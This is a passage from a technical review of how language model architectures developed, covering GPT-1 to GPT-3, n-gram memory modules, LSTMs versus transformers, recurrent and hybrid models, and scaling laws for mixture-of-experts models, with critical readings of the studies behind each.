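Up to this point, language models were mostly used as components of larger systems. A speech recogniser or translation system proposed candidate sentences, and the language model helped choose the most plausible one. Better language models reduced these systems' errors. Chen and Goodman, for example, found that better smoothing lowered the share of wrongly transcribed words by up to one percentage point.

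Training a model to predict text might also teach it about what the text describes. To predict the last word of "The capital of France is Paris", a model needs some geography, and to predict the end of a book review, it helps to know whether the reviewer liked the book. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network for a month on four GPUs to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data did not label which reviews were favourable, but one of the network's 4,096 units tracked this closely. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the whole network. The result was striking but narrow, since the network was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is unusually useful for prediction.

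OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) tried the idea on a wider range of tasks. Radford and colleagues used a transformer, which worked better in their tests than a recurrent network. They trained its 117 million parameters on about 7,000 unpublished books, which took a month on eight GPUs, and then trained the model further on labelled examples for each task. It set records on 9 of 12 benchmarks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence implies another. Without the training on books, the average score fell by almost 15 points.

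GPT-1's results showed that language modelling was good preparation for other tasks, but not that it was the best. Within months Google released BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. A BERT model of about the same size as GPT-1 averaged 79.6 on a widely used set of language tasks, compared with GPT-1's 75.1. A researcher who relied on benchmark scores in late 2018 would have chosen BERT.

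GPT-2 (2019) dropped the labelled examples. Radford and colleagues argued that text can contain both a description of a task and its answer. For example, a web page may contain an English sentence, a note that the French version follows, and then the French version. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also predict the translation. But no real model gets close to perfect prediction, and the argument does not establish how good a model has to be before it translates acceptably.

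The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 8 million web pages. With no task-specific training, it matched or beat three of four older systems on a test of conversational reading comprehension. It did poorly on other tasks. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, while systems that looked up documents answered 30 to 50%, and its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-2, described this performance as "still far from use-able" in practice. But scores generally rose with model size, and the largest model still underfitted its training text, so a bigger one would probably predict text better.

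### The decision to train GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the training run would cost about $4.6 million at the lowest cloud prices it could find, not counting staff or failed experiments. The project depended on the prediction that loss would keep falling as models grew, and on the separate prediction that lower loss would bring useful abilities.

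The first had strong support. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws described earlier, which held over many orders of magnitude of compute. Their formula implied that another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 21%. They had calculated that their formulas for compute and data would contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters, so the line had to bend by then, but GPT-3 was well short of that. (Later work revised their advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data.)

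Evidence for the second prediction was much weaker. A 21% fall would reduce a loss of 2.2 to about 1.75, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 11% to 17%. We can't tell from those numbers whether the model can translate or add. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether improvements in loss would carry over to language tasks. They also suggested that smooth progress in loss could hide large qualitative changes. GPT-2's scores gave the prediction some support, but they came from four model sizes, and several were so low that even rapid growth might not have produced useful performance.

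People who studied GPT-2 disagreed about whether it was a step toward general intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* (2019) that the model had picked up skills such as rough translation because they helped it predict text, and that a more general intelligence might learn the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020) that GPT-2 often failed at simple counting and at keeping track of where objects were, despite its enormous training text. He took this as a sign that prediction does not produce a model of the world, and urged researchers to invest in other approaches.

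Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more principled case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), written before GPT-3's release. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system that sees only words cannot learn it. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. It can manage small talk, but when one of them is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it has never connected the words with things. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem.

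*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper by Tom Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3, showed that loss kept following the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only a small deviation. GPT-3 also did much better than GPT-2 on the same tasks, especially when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Task | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
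|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational reading comprehension (F1 score) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Factual questions from web searches (% correct) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Last word of a passage (% correct) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

When given examples, GPT-3 also got every two-digit addition in its test right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. This jump was not visible in the smooth loss curve. The result refutes the claim in Bender and Koller's appendix, but not their main argument, which is about what counts as understanding, not test scores. Marcus's doubts also remained partly justified, since GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right.

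The evidence available in early 2020 supported a confident forecast of GPT-3's loss, but little more than a guess that its scores on tests of ability would go up. OpenAI could sensibly train the model without being confident about its abilities, because the estimated cost of the run was less than half a percent of the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in the company in 2019. If the abilities had not appeared, OpenAI would have lost a few million dollars and learned that lowering the loss was not enough to produce them. If they did appear, it would have a single model for many tasks and a method that more compute could improve. A researcher who put the chance of success at one in five could reasonably have supported the run, and declining to predict success was not a mistake.

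### N-grams as a complement to neural models

Neural models replaced n-grams in most uses, but n-grams still held information that the networks lacked. In 2016 Jozefowicz and colleagues got a perplexity of 26.1 by averaging ten recurrent networks, and lowered it to 23.7 by adding a model based on n-grams and sequences with gaps.

*Infini-gram* (2024), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, returned to plain counting with trillions of tokens. Its model has no fixed n, and instead uses an index of the whole corpus to find the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in it, then counts what came next. The model predicted the next token of human-written text correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Mixing its predictions with those of Llama 2, a neural model with 70 billion parameters, lowered perplexity by 12%. The benefit was generally smaller for larger neural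 models of the same family, and Liu and colleagues warned that mixing might harm open-ended writing, where one irrelevant token can make the text digress.

The Chinese company DeepSeek instead built n-grams into the network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a module called Engram, which uses the last two or three tokens to look up learned lists of numbers in large tables. Different sequences can share an entry, and the same words can mean different things, so a gate compares each entry with the context and reduces its influence when they don't match. A lookup takes the same small amount of work however big the table is, so engineers can add parameters without adding much compute.

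They compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same compute per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, but one gave up 17 of its 72 selectable experts to make room for 5.7 billion parameters of n-gram tables. Its loss was 1.622 instead of 1.634. It needed about 46,000 training steps to match what the other reached in 50,000, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.09. Benchmark scores rose by more than this suggests: from 50.9 to 55.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. (The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores in the results table differ by 3.0.)

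Cheng and colleagues found that giving the tables 20 to 25% of the spare parameters worked best at both 2 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP. This threefold range of compute is too narrow to show whether the best share, or the gain, stays the same at the frontier.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model that uses Engram. Its accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure people and works, fell by 36.8 points from 52.4. This shows that the model stores many facts in the tables, but it doesn't show that the tables let it store more facts overall, because a model trained without them would have stored facts elsewhere. In the matched comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the tables raised the PopQA score by only 0.2 points, from 19.2 to 19.4.

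The tables matter most for the rare sequences that once made smoothing necessary. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", Chen and colleagues found that the gate was nearly closed at "The" and most open at the fragments of the title, which were rare or absent in the text they used for counting. The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash hold 196 billion parameters, more than all of GPT-3, and the rest of the network holds 552 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the tables cover sequences of up to four tokens. In the earlier experiments, where the tables had 1.6 billion parameters, including four-token sequences made the loss slightly worse, though Cheng and colleagues suggested that longer sequences might help with larger tables.

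## Recurrent networks: displaced by the transformer, then partly revived

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, overtook recurrent networks soon after they had overtaken n-grams. Its lead grew with compute, so small experiments understated it. Recurrent layers have since come back in a changed form, usually mixed with transformer layers, partly because models now read much longer inputs and developers have to pay for running them as well as training them.

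### Fixed memory and growing memory

The standard recurrent network before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Its running summary of the text, called the state, is a list of numbers whose length never changes. At token t the LSTM updates the state by the rule

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t.

Here c is the state and g is new information from the current token. Each entry in the state has its own forget gate f and input gate i, which are numbers between 0 and 1. An entry can persist for many tokens if its forget gate stays near 1, but is erased if the gate is near 0.

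The network does the same amount of work for every token, so a text twice as long takes twice as long to read. But everything the network may need later has to fit into the same list. Training is also slow because the gates depend on the network's output at the previous token, so even a GPU can't start on the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999.

A transformer keeps a full record instead. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It then gives every position i up to the current position t a weight

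w_i = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key, and the sum runs over all positions up to t. The output is the average of the values with these weights. Tokens whose keys match the query dominate the average, so the layer can retrieve a name from thousands of tokens earlier without having squeezed it into a summary.

During training the whole text is known in advance, so a GPU can compute all positions at once. But the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of positions to compare, and one of 100,000 tokens about 5 billion. When the model generates text, it also has to store the keys and values of every earlier token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that in a model with 7 billion parameters, one standard attention layer needs 512 MiB of memory for a text of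 32,000 tokens. A modern recurrent layer needs 1.05 MiB at any length. Many transformers share keys and values within the layer, which cuts the 512 MiB to 128 MiB, but the memory needed still grows with the text.

### The widening gap between LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the irreducible loss of 1.9), and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 (2.5 above it). The fitted reducible loss was 39.7·C^-0.067 for the LSTM and 86.2·C^-0.093 for the transformer, where C is compute. If these fits are extended to 2017 levels of compute, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss.

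Gundlach and colleagues measured the four later refinements by undoing them in a "retro" transformer, which reversed changes to the activation function, the normalisation, the way the model encodes word order, and the learning-rate schedule. The retro model's exponent was 0.089, so the two transformers' curves were almost parallel. The gains from the refinements measured one at a time multiply to 3.55-fold, but together the refinements gave only a 1.3-fold gain. Removing one part from a system designed around it exaggerates what that part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

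The transformer was already ahead at both loss levels, so a small experiment would have picked the right design. But a researcher who measured a 7.9-fold gain and assumed it was constant would have underestimated the extrapolated gain for 2017 by a factor of about ten. Comparing the two designs at a second loss level would have shown that the gain was growing.

### The claim that two changes explain 88% of progress

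Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute they give for a notable model in 2023, and estimated how much more efficient training had become since the LSTM. Efficiency gains multiply, so they took logarithms to get quantities that add up and can be divided into shares.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
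| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later refinements and sparse expert layers | 2.6 | 12% |

The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and together make up the 88%, which is a share of only the gains the researchers could reconstruct. An earlier statistical analysis of historical models estimated the whole improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, and the first two gains account for less than three quarters of that on a log scale. The factor of 6.5 between the two totals might come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations, or errors in the fitted exponents.

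The fitted lines are extrapolated to about 65,000 times the compute of the largest training runs, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The result also depends heavily on which model is assigned the 2023 budget. According to the printed fits, the retro transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 230 if the LSTM has that budget and about 1,400 if the transformer has it. The published figure, 352 times 3.7 (about 1,300), is close to the second.

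The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had only one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested and had a shallower curve, but that doesn't show that one layer would still be best in a model a thousand times larger. All the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's gradient was cut off after 32, following a recipe from 2017. This left the LSTM little chance to learn from words further back, which might have flattened its curve. The short sequences also gave the transformer less context, so the two effects may partly cancel. The transformer's exponent agrees with those in a larger study that used the same tokenizer, but the researchers found very little work on how LSTMs scale.

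In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930, about twice the figure in the latest text. The scale-dependent share barely changed between versions, from "close to 90%" to 88%. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers had steeper curves than LSTMs. We can therefore be fairly confident that the transformer's lead over older LSTMs grew with compute, but the size of the gain in 2023 is uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction.

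### Recurrent layers that train in parallel

The evidence against LSTMs did not apply to every recurrent network. LSTMs trained slowly because their gates depend on the previous output, and researchers found ways to remove that dependence. In Mamba, a state-space model, the gates depend only on the current token. State-space models use equations from control engineering that describe a system by a hidden state that changes over time.

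When the gates are known in advance, a GPU can merge steps. Suppose the first step turns the state s into a₁s + b₁, and the second multiplies the result by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they give a₂a₁s + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single step. A GPU can therefore merge neighbouring steps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, processing 8,192 tokens in 13 rounds of merging instead of 8,192 sequential steps.

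Linear attention reaches a similar layer by simplifying attention. Without the exponential and the normalisation, attention outputs Σ(q_t·k_i)v_i. This equals S_t·q_t, where S_t is a fixed-size matrix to which each token adds v_t·k_tᵀ, so the layer no longer has to store every key and value. Newer versions add a forget gate, so old information fades. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) points out that small gate values make these layers favour recent tokens at the start of training, because the gates multiply across tokens. Even a gate of 0.9 leaves only about half a percent of a token's original contribution after 50 tokens.

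The xLSTM is a similar redesign of the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with Llama 2-style transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude. When each design used its best size, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss. But recurrent layers need less compute, so the same budget allowed a larger xLSTM.

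Longer inputs increased this advantage. Beck and colleagues found that the best transformer for a fixed compute budget became much smaller as training sequences grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, because attention used more of the compute. The best xLSTM shrank only slightly. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the xLSTM produced its first token in 30 to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. After the first token, the largest xLSTM generated each token faster than the smallest transformer.

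Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company connected with xLSTM, and their transformer used a 2023 attention design without later efficiency improvements. They also measured only loss and speed, and a model can have a low average loss but still do badly on the few predictions that depend on one detail far back in the input.

Recurrent layers save little time on short texts. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), earlier work found that linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so its developers had little reason to want such layers, but some models in 2026 accept a million tokens. Researchers could already see from the formula for attention in 2017 that its computation grows with the square of the input length, so they could have foreseen that very long inputs would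 favour recurrence. They had no similar way to predict how soon users would want long inputs, or whether a recurrent layer could match attention's quality.

### Hybrid models

A fixed-size state still has limits, as Merrill and colleagues showed with small artificial tasks. When a model had to look up one bit in a list, a purely recurrent network was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, while guessing would give 50%. A transformer was almost perfect at this task. When the model had to follow a variable through a long series of updates, the recurrent network was almost perfect and the transformer's accuracy dropped rapidly. A hybrid with both kinds of layer did well on both tasks and on a third that combined them.

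Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and three recurrent layers for every attention layer. It needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size, to reach the same score on MMLU. On a test of retrieval from 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method for extending their context.

In smaller runs, with models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, the exponents of the two designs were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrid's advantage came mainly from a 12% lower coefficient for data. Because the exponent was only about 0.22, that reduction is equivalent to training on nearly 1.8 times as many tokens, other things being equal. Merrill and colleagues project savings of 1.3-fold for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.9-fold for one with 70 billion. However, the larger model is far outside the range they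 tested, and even at 10^22 FLOP the uncertainty in the predicted loss is wide enough that the two designs might not differ.

In these fits, the purely recurrent model had the lowest estimated loss at small parameter budgets, but the hybrid was better at medium and large ones. A team that tested only the smallest models might have dropped attention altogether.

Like Olmo Hybrid, the transformer in this comparison, Olmo 3, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The rest use sliding-window attention, which covers only the last few thousand tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaced these with recurrent layers. The result is good evidence that recurrent layers work better than sliding-window layers in that role, but much weaker evidence about whether a hybrid can match a model with full attention in every layer.

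Developers may choose a hybrid simply because it costs less to run. The chip company Nvidia uses mostly Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers in its Nemotron 3 family. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that attention has to read a store of keys and values that grows as the model generates text, whereas Mamba-2 keeps a state of constant size. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model of this type with 31.6 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion.

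Speed comparisons between finished products do not isolate the effect of recurrence. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the Super model, with 120 billion parameters, produced text 2.34 times as fast as Qwen3.5, a model of similar size, in a simulated 20-turn task. But storing numbers at lower precision had by itself made Super 2.43 times as fast. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

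### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax instead returned to full attention. Its models MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 had combined full attention with lightning attention, a form of linear attention. M2, released in October 2025, has 229.9 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) explained the change on 30 October, after many people had asked about it.

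In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, recalled that small hybrids had looked just as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The team designed a test for this weakness that took little compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that the test didn't cover.

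Sun also gave practical reasons:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors, and M1 had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.
- Many linear designs spend their time moving data in and out of memory, which leaves much of a GPU's computing power idle. Counts of FLOP miss this.
- Servers save money by reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. Software for doing this with linear attention was still immature.
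- Training data changes constantly, and an experiment on last month's mixture "might yield the opposite conclusion today".

In theory, Sun wrote, linear attention becomes cheaper at a few thousand tokens, but only after engineers have solved these problems.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report, reports measurements of a related design. The team converted a full-attention model into a hybrid with sliding-window attention and continued training it for up to trillions of tokens.

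| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating with the help of a long reference text | 60 | 45 |

A researcher who looked only at the first two rows would have approved the design that needs less compute. Results were more mixed after further training, when full attention scored higher on fixing software bugs (54.7 against 50.2) but lower on a simulated retail service job (62.3 against 67.5).

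These numbers support full attention over sliding windows, but they don't show how a hybrid with linear attention would have done. The hybrid may also have done worse because it was converted rather than trained from scratch. Sun found that models form many of their long-range attention patterns early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. Linear attention is reported to be weaker at multi-hop reasoning, but without published scores.

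Even so, the announcement made others doubt their plans. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025), whose team was betting on hybrids, described the fear of wasting compute on a dead end after a major laboratory had said the approach failed at scale. A day later, Scholak updated the article to cover a new result from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reported that their hybrid beat full attention in matched comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Its recurrent layers have a finer-grained forget gate, which lets different parts of the state fade at different rates.

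Moonshot then used the design in a much larger model, Kimi K3, announced in July (Kimi, 2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens of input. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, almost the same proportions as Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters. Moonshot had to write new software for reusing saved computation, one of the problems on Sun's list, and says that coding requests can now do this more than 90% of the time. It also reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, but it changed several other parts of the model and its training, so the gain from recurrence is unknown. K3 does show that a hybrid can be among the most capable open models, which MiniMax's experience had put in doubt.

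MiniMax left full attention again in 2026, this time for sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which a small component that uses little compute scores blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 of them. Ordinary attention then works on only those 2,048 tokens. Because the layer keeps the full record, it can still use a skipped token later, whereas a recurrent layer may already have overwritten it. A model with 109 billion parameters that used this layer, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, matched full attention on benchmarks. With a million tokens of input, it processed the prompt 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax released M3, a model that uses the method.

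Moonshot has since combined the two approaches. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 recurrent layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse-attention layers, which also select up to 2,048 earlier tokens each time.

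## Mixture-of-experts models

Sparse attention saves compute by comparing each token with only part of the text. Mixture-of-experts models save compute in the feed-forward layer, the transformer's other main component, by using only some of the layer's parameters for each token. The idea dates from 1991, but most large developers adopted it only in the 2020s. A careful 2022 study projected that its benefit would disappear in very large models, but a 2024 study found that the benefit grows with scale.

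### How a router divides the work

The feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, describe the usual form. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a learned matrix to get a score h_i for each expert, and converts the scores into weights:

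p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j).

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights p_i. Its output is the sum of p_i·E_i(x) over those experts, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The layer doesn't run the other experts on that token.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recent example, Ling-mini-beta, from the Chinese company Ant Group. Each expert layer has 384 experts, from which the router picks 12, plus one shared expert that processes every token. So 13 of 385 experts, or 3.4%, process each token. The model uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, or 4.9%. This share is higher than 3.4% because attention and some other parts always run. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so each token takes about as much compute as in a dense model with 0.85 billion parameters. Doubling the number of experts while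 still picking 12 would nearly double the model's total parameters, but the only extra work per token would be scoring the additional experts.

### Why experts stayed marginal

In the mixture-of-experts model that Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991, each expert was an entire network, and the mixture worked much like averaging several models. In 2013 other researchers built experts into the layers of a single network, but every expert still ran on every example, so the design saved no compute.

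Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, placed a layer with up to thousands of experts between two LSTM layers and ran only a handful for each word. They also explained why earlier attempts at this kind of saving had disappointed:

- Routers tend to favour a few experts. These get more training and improve, so the router picks them even more often. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for uneven use.
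- GPUs are efficient only when they process many examples at once. If a router picks 4 of 4,096 experts, a batch of 100,000 tokens leaves each expert with about 98. The team pooled batches from many GPUs to give each expert more.
- Experts sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel across the network and back. A GPU can do thousands of operations in the time it takes to send one number, so small experts leave it waiting.
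- Earlier experiments used at most 600,000 images, which was too little data to train millions of parameters, let alone billions.

On the news benchmark that Jozefowicz and colleagues had used for recurrent networks, the mixture-of-experts model with the smallest compute budget reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes through the data, compared with 34.7 for the best earlier model. Training it took nearly twelve times less arithmetic but only about eight times fewer GPU-hours (240 instead of 1,888), because each GPU did about a third less arithmetic per second.

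The largest model, with 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, did worse than smaller ones. According to Fedus and colleagues, little follow-up work appeared for several years, while researchers concentrated on the transformer. Google revived the idea by putting expert layers into transformers, with GShard in 2020 and the Switch Transformer in 2021. Switch sent each token to a single expert and used smaller starting weights to make training more stable. *Switch Transformers* (2021) describes the resulting model as easier to understand and stable to train. Switch trained 4 to 7 times as fast as comparable dense models on the same hardware. But the version with 1.6 trillion parameters did poorly when Google trained it further on reasoning tasks, so it was unclear how useful the extra parameters were.

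### The projection that experts would stop helping

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models, some dense for comparison and the rest using one of three routing methods. The models had between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters active per token, and up to 512 experts. Adding experts helped at every size, but helped larger models less. With the best routing method, doubling the number of experts lowered loss by 2.4% in the smallest models and 1.3% in the largest.

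Apart from a correction for very low and very high numbers of experts, their formula for the loss L was

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d.

The benefit of adding experts depends on the slope b + c·log N. For the best method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, so the slope is negative for small models and rises to zero at log N = 12, or a trillion active parameters. With unrounded coefficients, the benefit disappeared at 937 billion parameters for this method and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) had also found that the advantage narrowed with scale, so the projection did not look like an accident of one experiment.

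However, Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 130 billion tokens and made every expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced.

All the models were trained on 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones got less training per parameter. The smallest had about 8,700 tokens for each active parameter and the largest had 100. A model at the 937-billion cut-off would have had one token for every seven parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a dense model published later in 2022, had 20 tokens for every parameter. A shortage of data affects experts more because each one learns only from the tokens it receives. If a router picks one of 64 experts for each token, an average expert receives only 2 billion of the 130 billion tokens. The formula ties the shrinking benefit to model size, but at least part of it came from too little training.

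Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied both quantities in more than 100 experiments. They used 16 to 130 billion training tokens and split each expert into up to 16 smaller ones. Suppose a designer splits each of 64 experts into eight and sends every token to eight of the pieces. Compute per token hardly changes, but the router can now choose from about 10^17 combinations instead of 64. Krajewski and colleagues call the number of pieces the granularity, G. Their fitted losses were

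expert models: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

dense models: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127,

where D is the number of training tokens and N now counts all parameters, active or not.

The larger exponent on D means that expert models gain more from additional data. When developers divide compute optimally between N and D, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents on N and D. This exponent is 0.0645 for expert models and 0.0632 for dense ones, so the compute-equivalent gain of expert models grows with scale. This is true even with full-sized experts (G = 1), so letting the training data grow with the model is enough to change the sign of the extrapolation. Smaller experts increase the gain further.

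Krajewski and colleagues argue that when training length is fixed, dense models eventually overtake expert models because both are badly undertrained. Their formula only partly supports this. With 130 billion tokens and 64 full-sized experts, the expert model's advantage in loss shrinks from 0.34 at 100 million active parameters to 0.27 at a trillion, but never disappears. The cut-off that Clark and colleagues calculated probably also reflects the difficulty of extrapolating that far.

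Clark and colleagues gave most of the necessary warnings themselves. They expected the cut-off to rise with more training tokens, and noted that an error in the second decimal place of b could move the cut-off by orders of magnitude. In an appendix, they trained their smallest models on four times as many tokens. Loss fell by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts, direct evidence that experts benefit more from data. Later in 2022, Fedus and colleagues also pointed out that the cut-off depended on the 130 billion training tokens. A careful reader could have predicted that the cut-off would move, but probably not that the gain would grow with scale. A table in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws for expert models, and only the one by Clark and colleagues leaves out the amount of training data.

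### Estimates of the gain

| Study | Training compute of the expert model | Compute-equivalent gain over a dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues | modest budgets | about 4, and less at larger scale |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 10^20 FLOP | 20 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | above 10^25 FLOP | over 40 |
| Tian and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | over 7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | any | 2 |

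The highest figure, for 10^25 FLOP, is the least certain. The largest training runs by Krajewski and colleagues used at most about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates a small difference in exponents to more than 100,000 times as much compute.

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each compute budget, because the best settings change considerably with compute. They believe Krajewski and colleagues got higher estimates partly from using the same settings throughout and partly from activating a smaller share of the experts. Both groups found that the gain grows with compute. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a design with a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP would have a gain of about 4.4 at 10^20 FLOP. They also found that the best expert model for a given budget is smaller than the best dense model and trains on more data. By their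 fits, the best amount of training data at 10^20 FLOP is about 34 billion tokens for an expert model and 22 billion for a dense one.

To test the prediction, they trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, although the dense model used about seven times as much compute. Ling-mini-beta had a slightly higher average benchmark score, 45.5 compared with 44.0, but it scored 16 points higher on a demanding programming test and 12 points lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

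Gundlach and colleagues took their constant factor of 2 from published comparisons, most of which put the gain at 2 or less. They acknowledge that newer ways of scaling expert models may make the gain depend on compute, and Forethought argues that it does. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise their total efficiency gain for 2023 from 3,360 to about 12,000, but the factor of 7 comes from a 2025 design. A factor of 2 may be fair for the period they studied, but it is probably too low for current models.

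### Compute or engineering?

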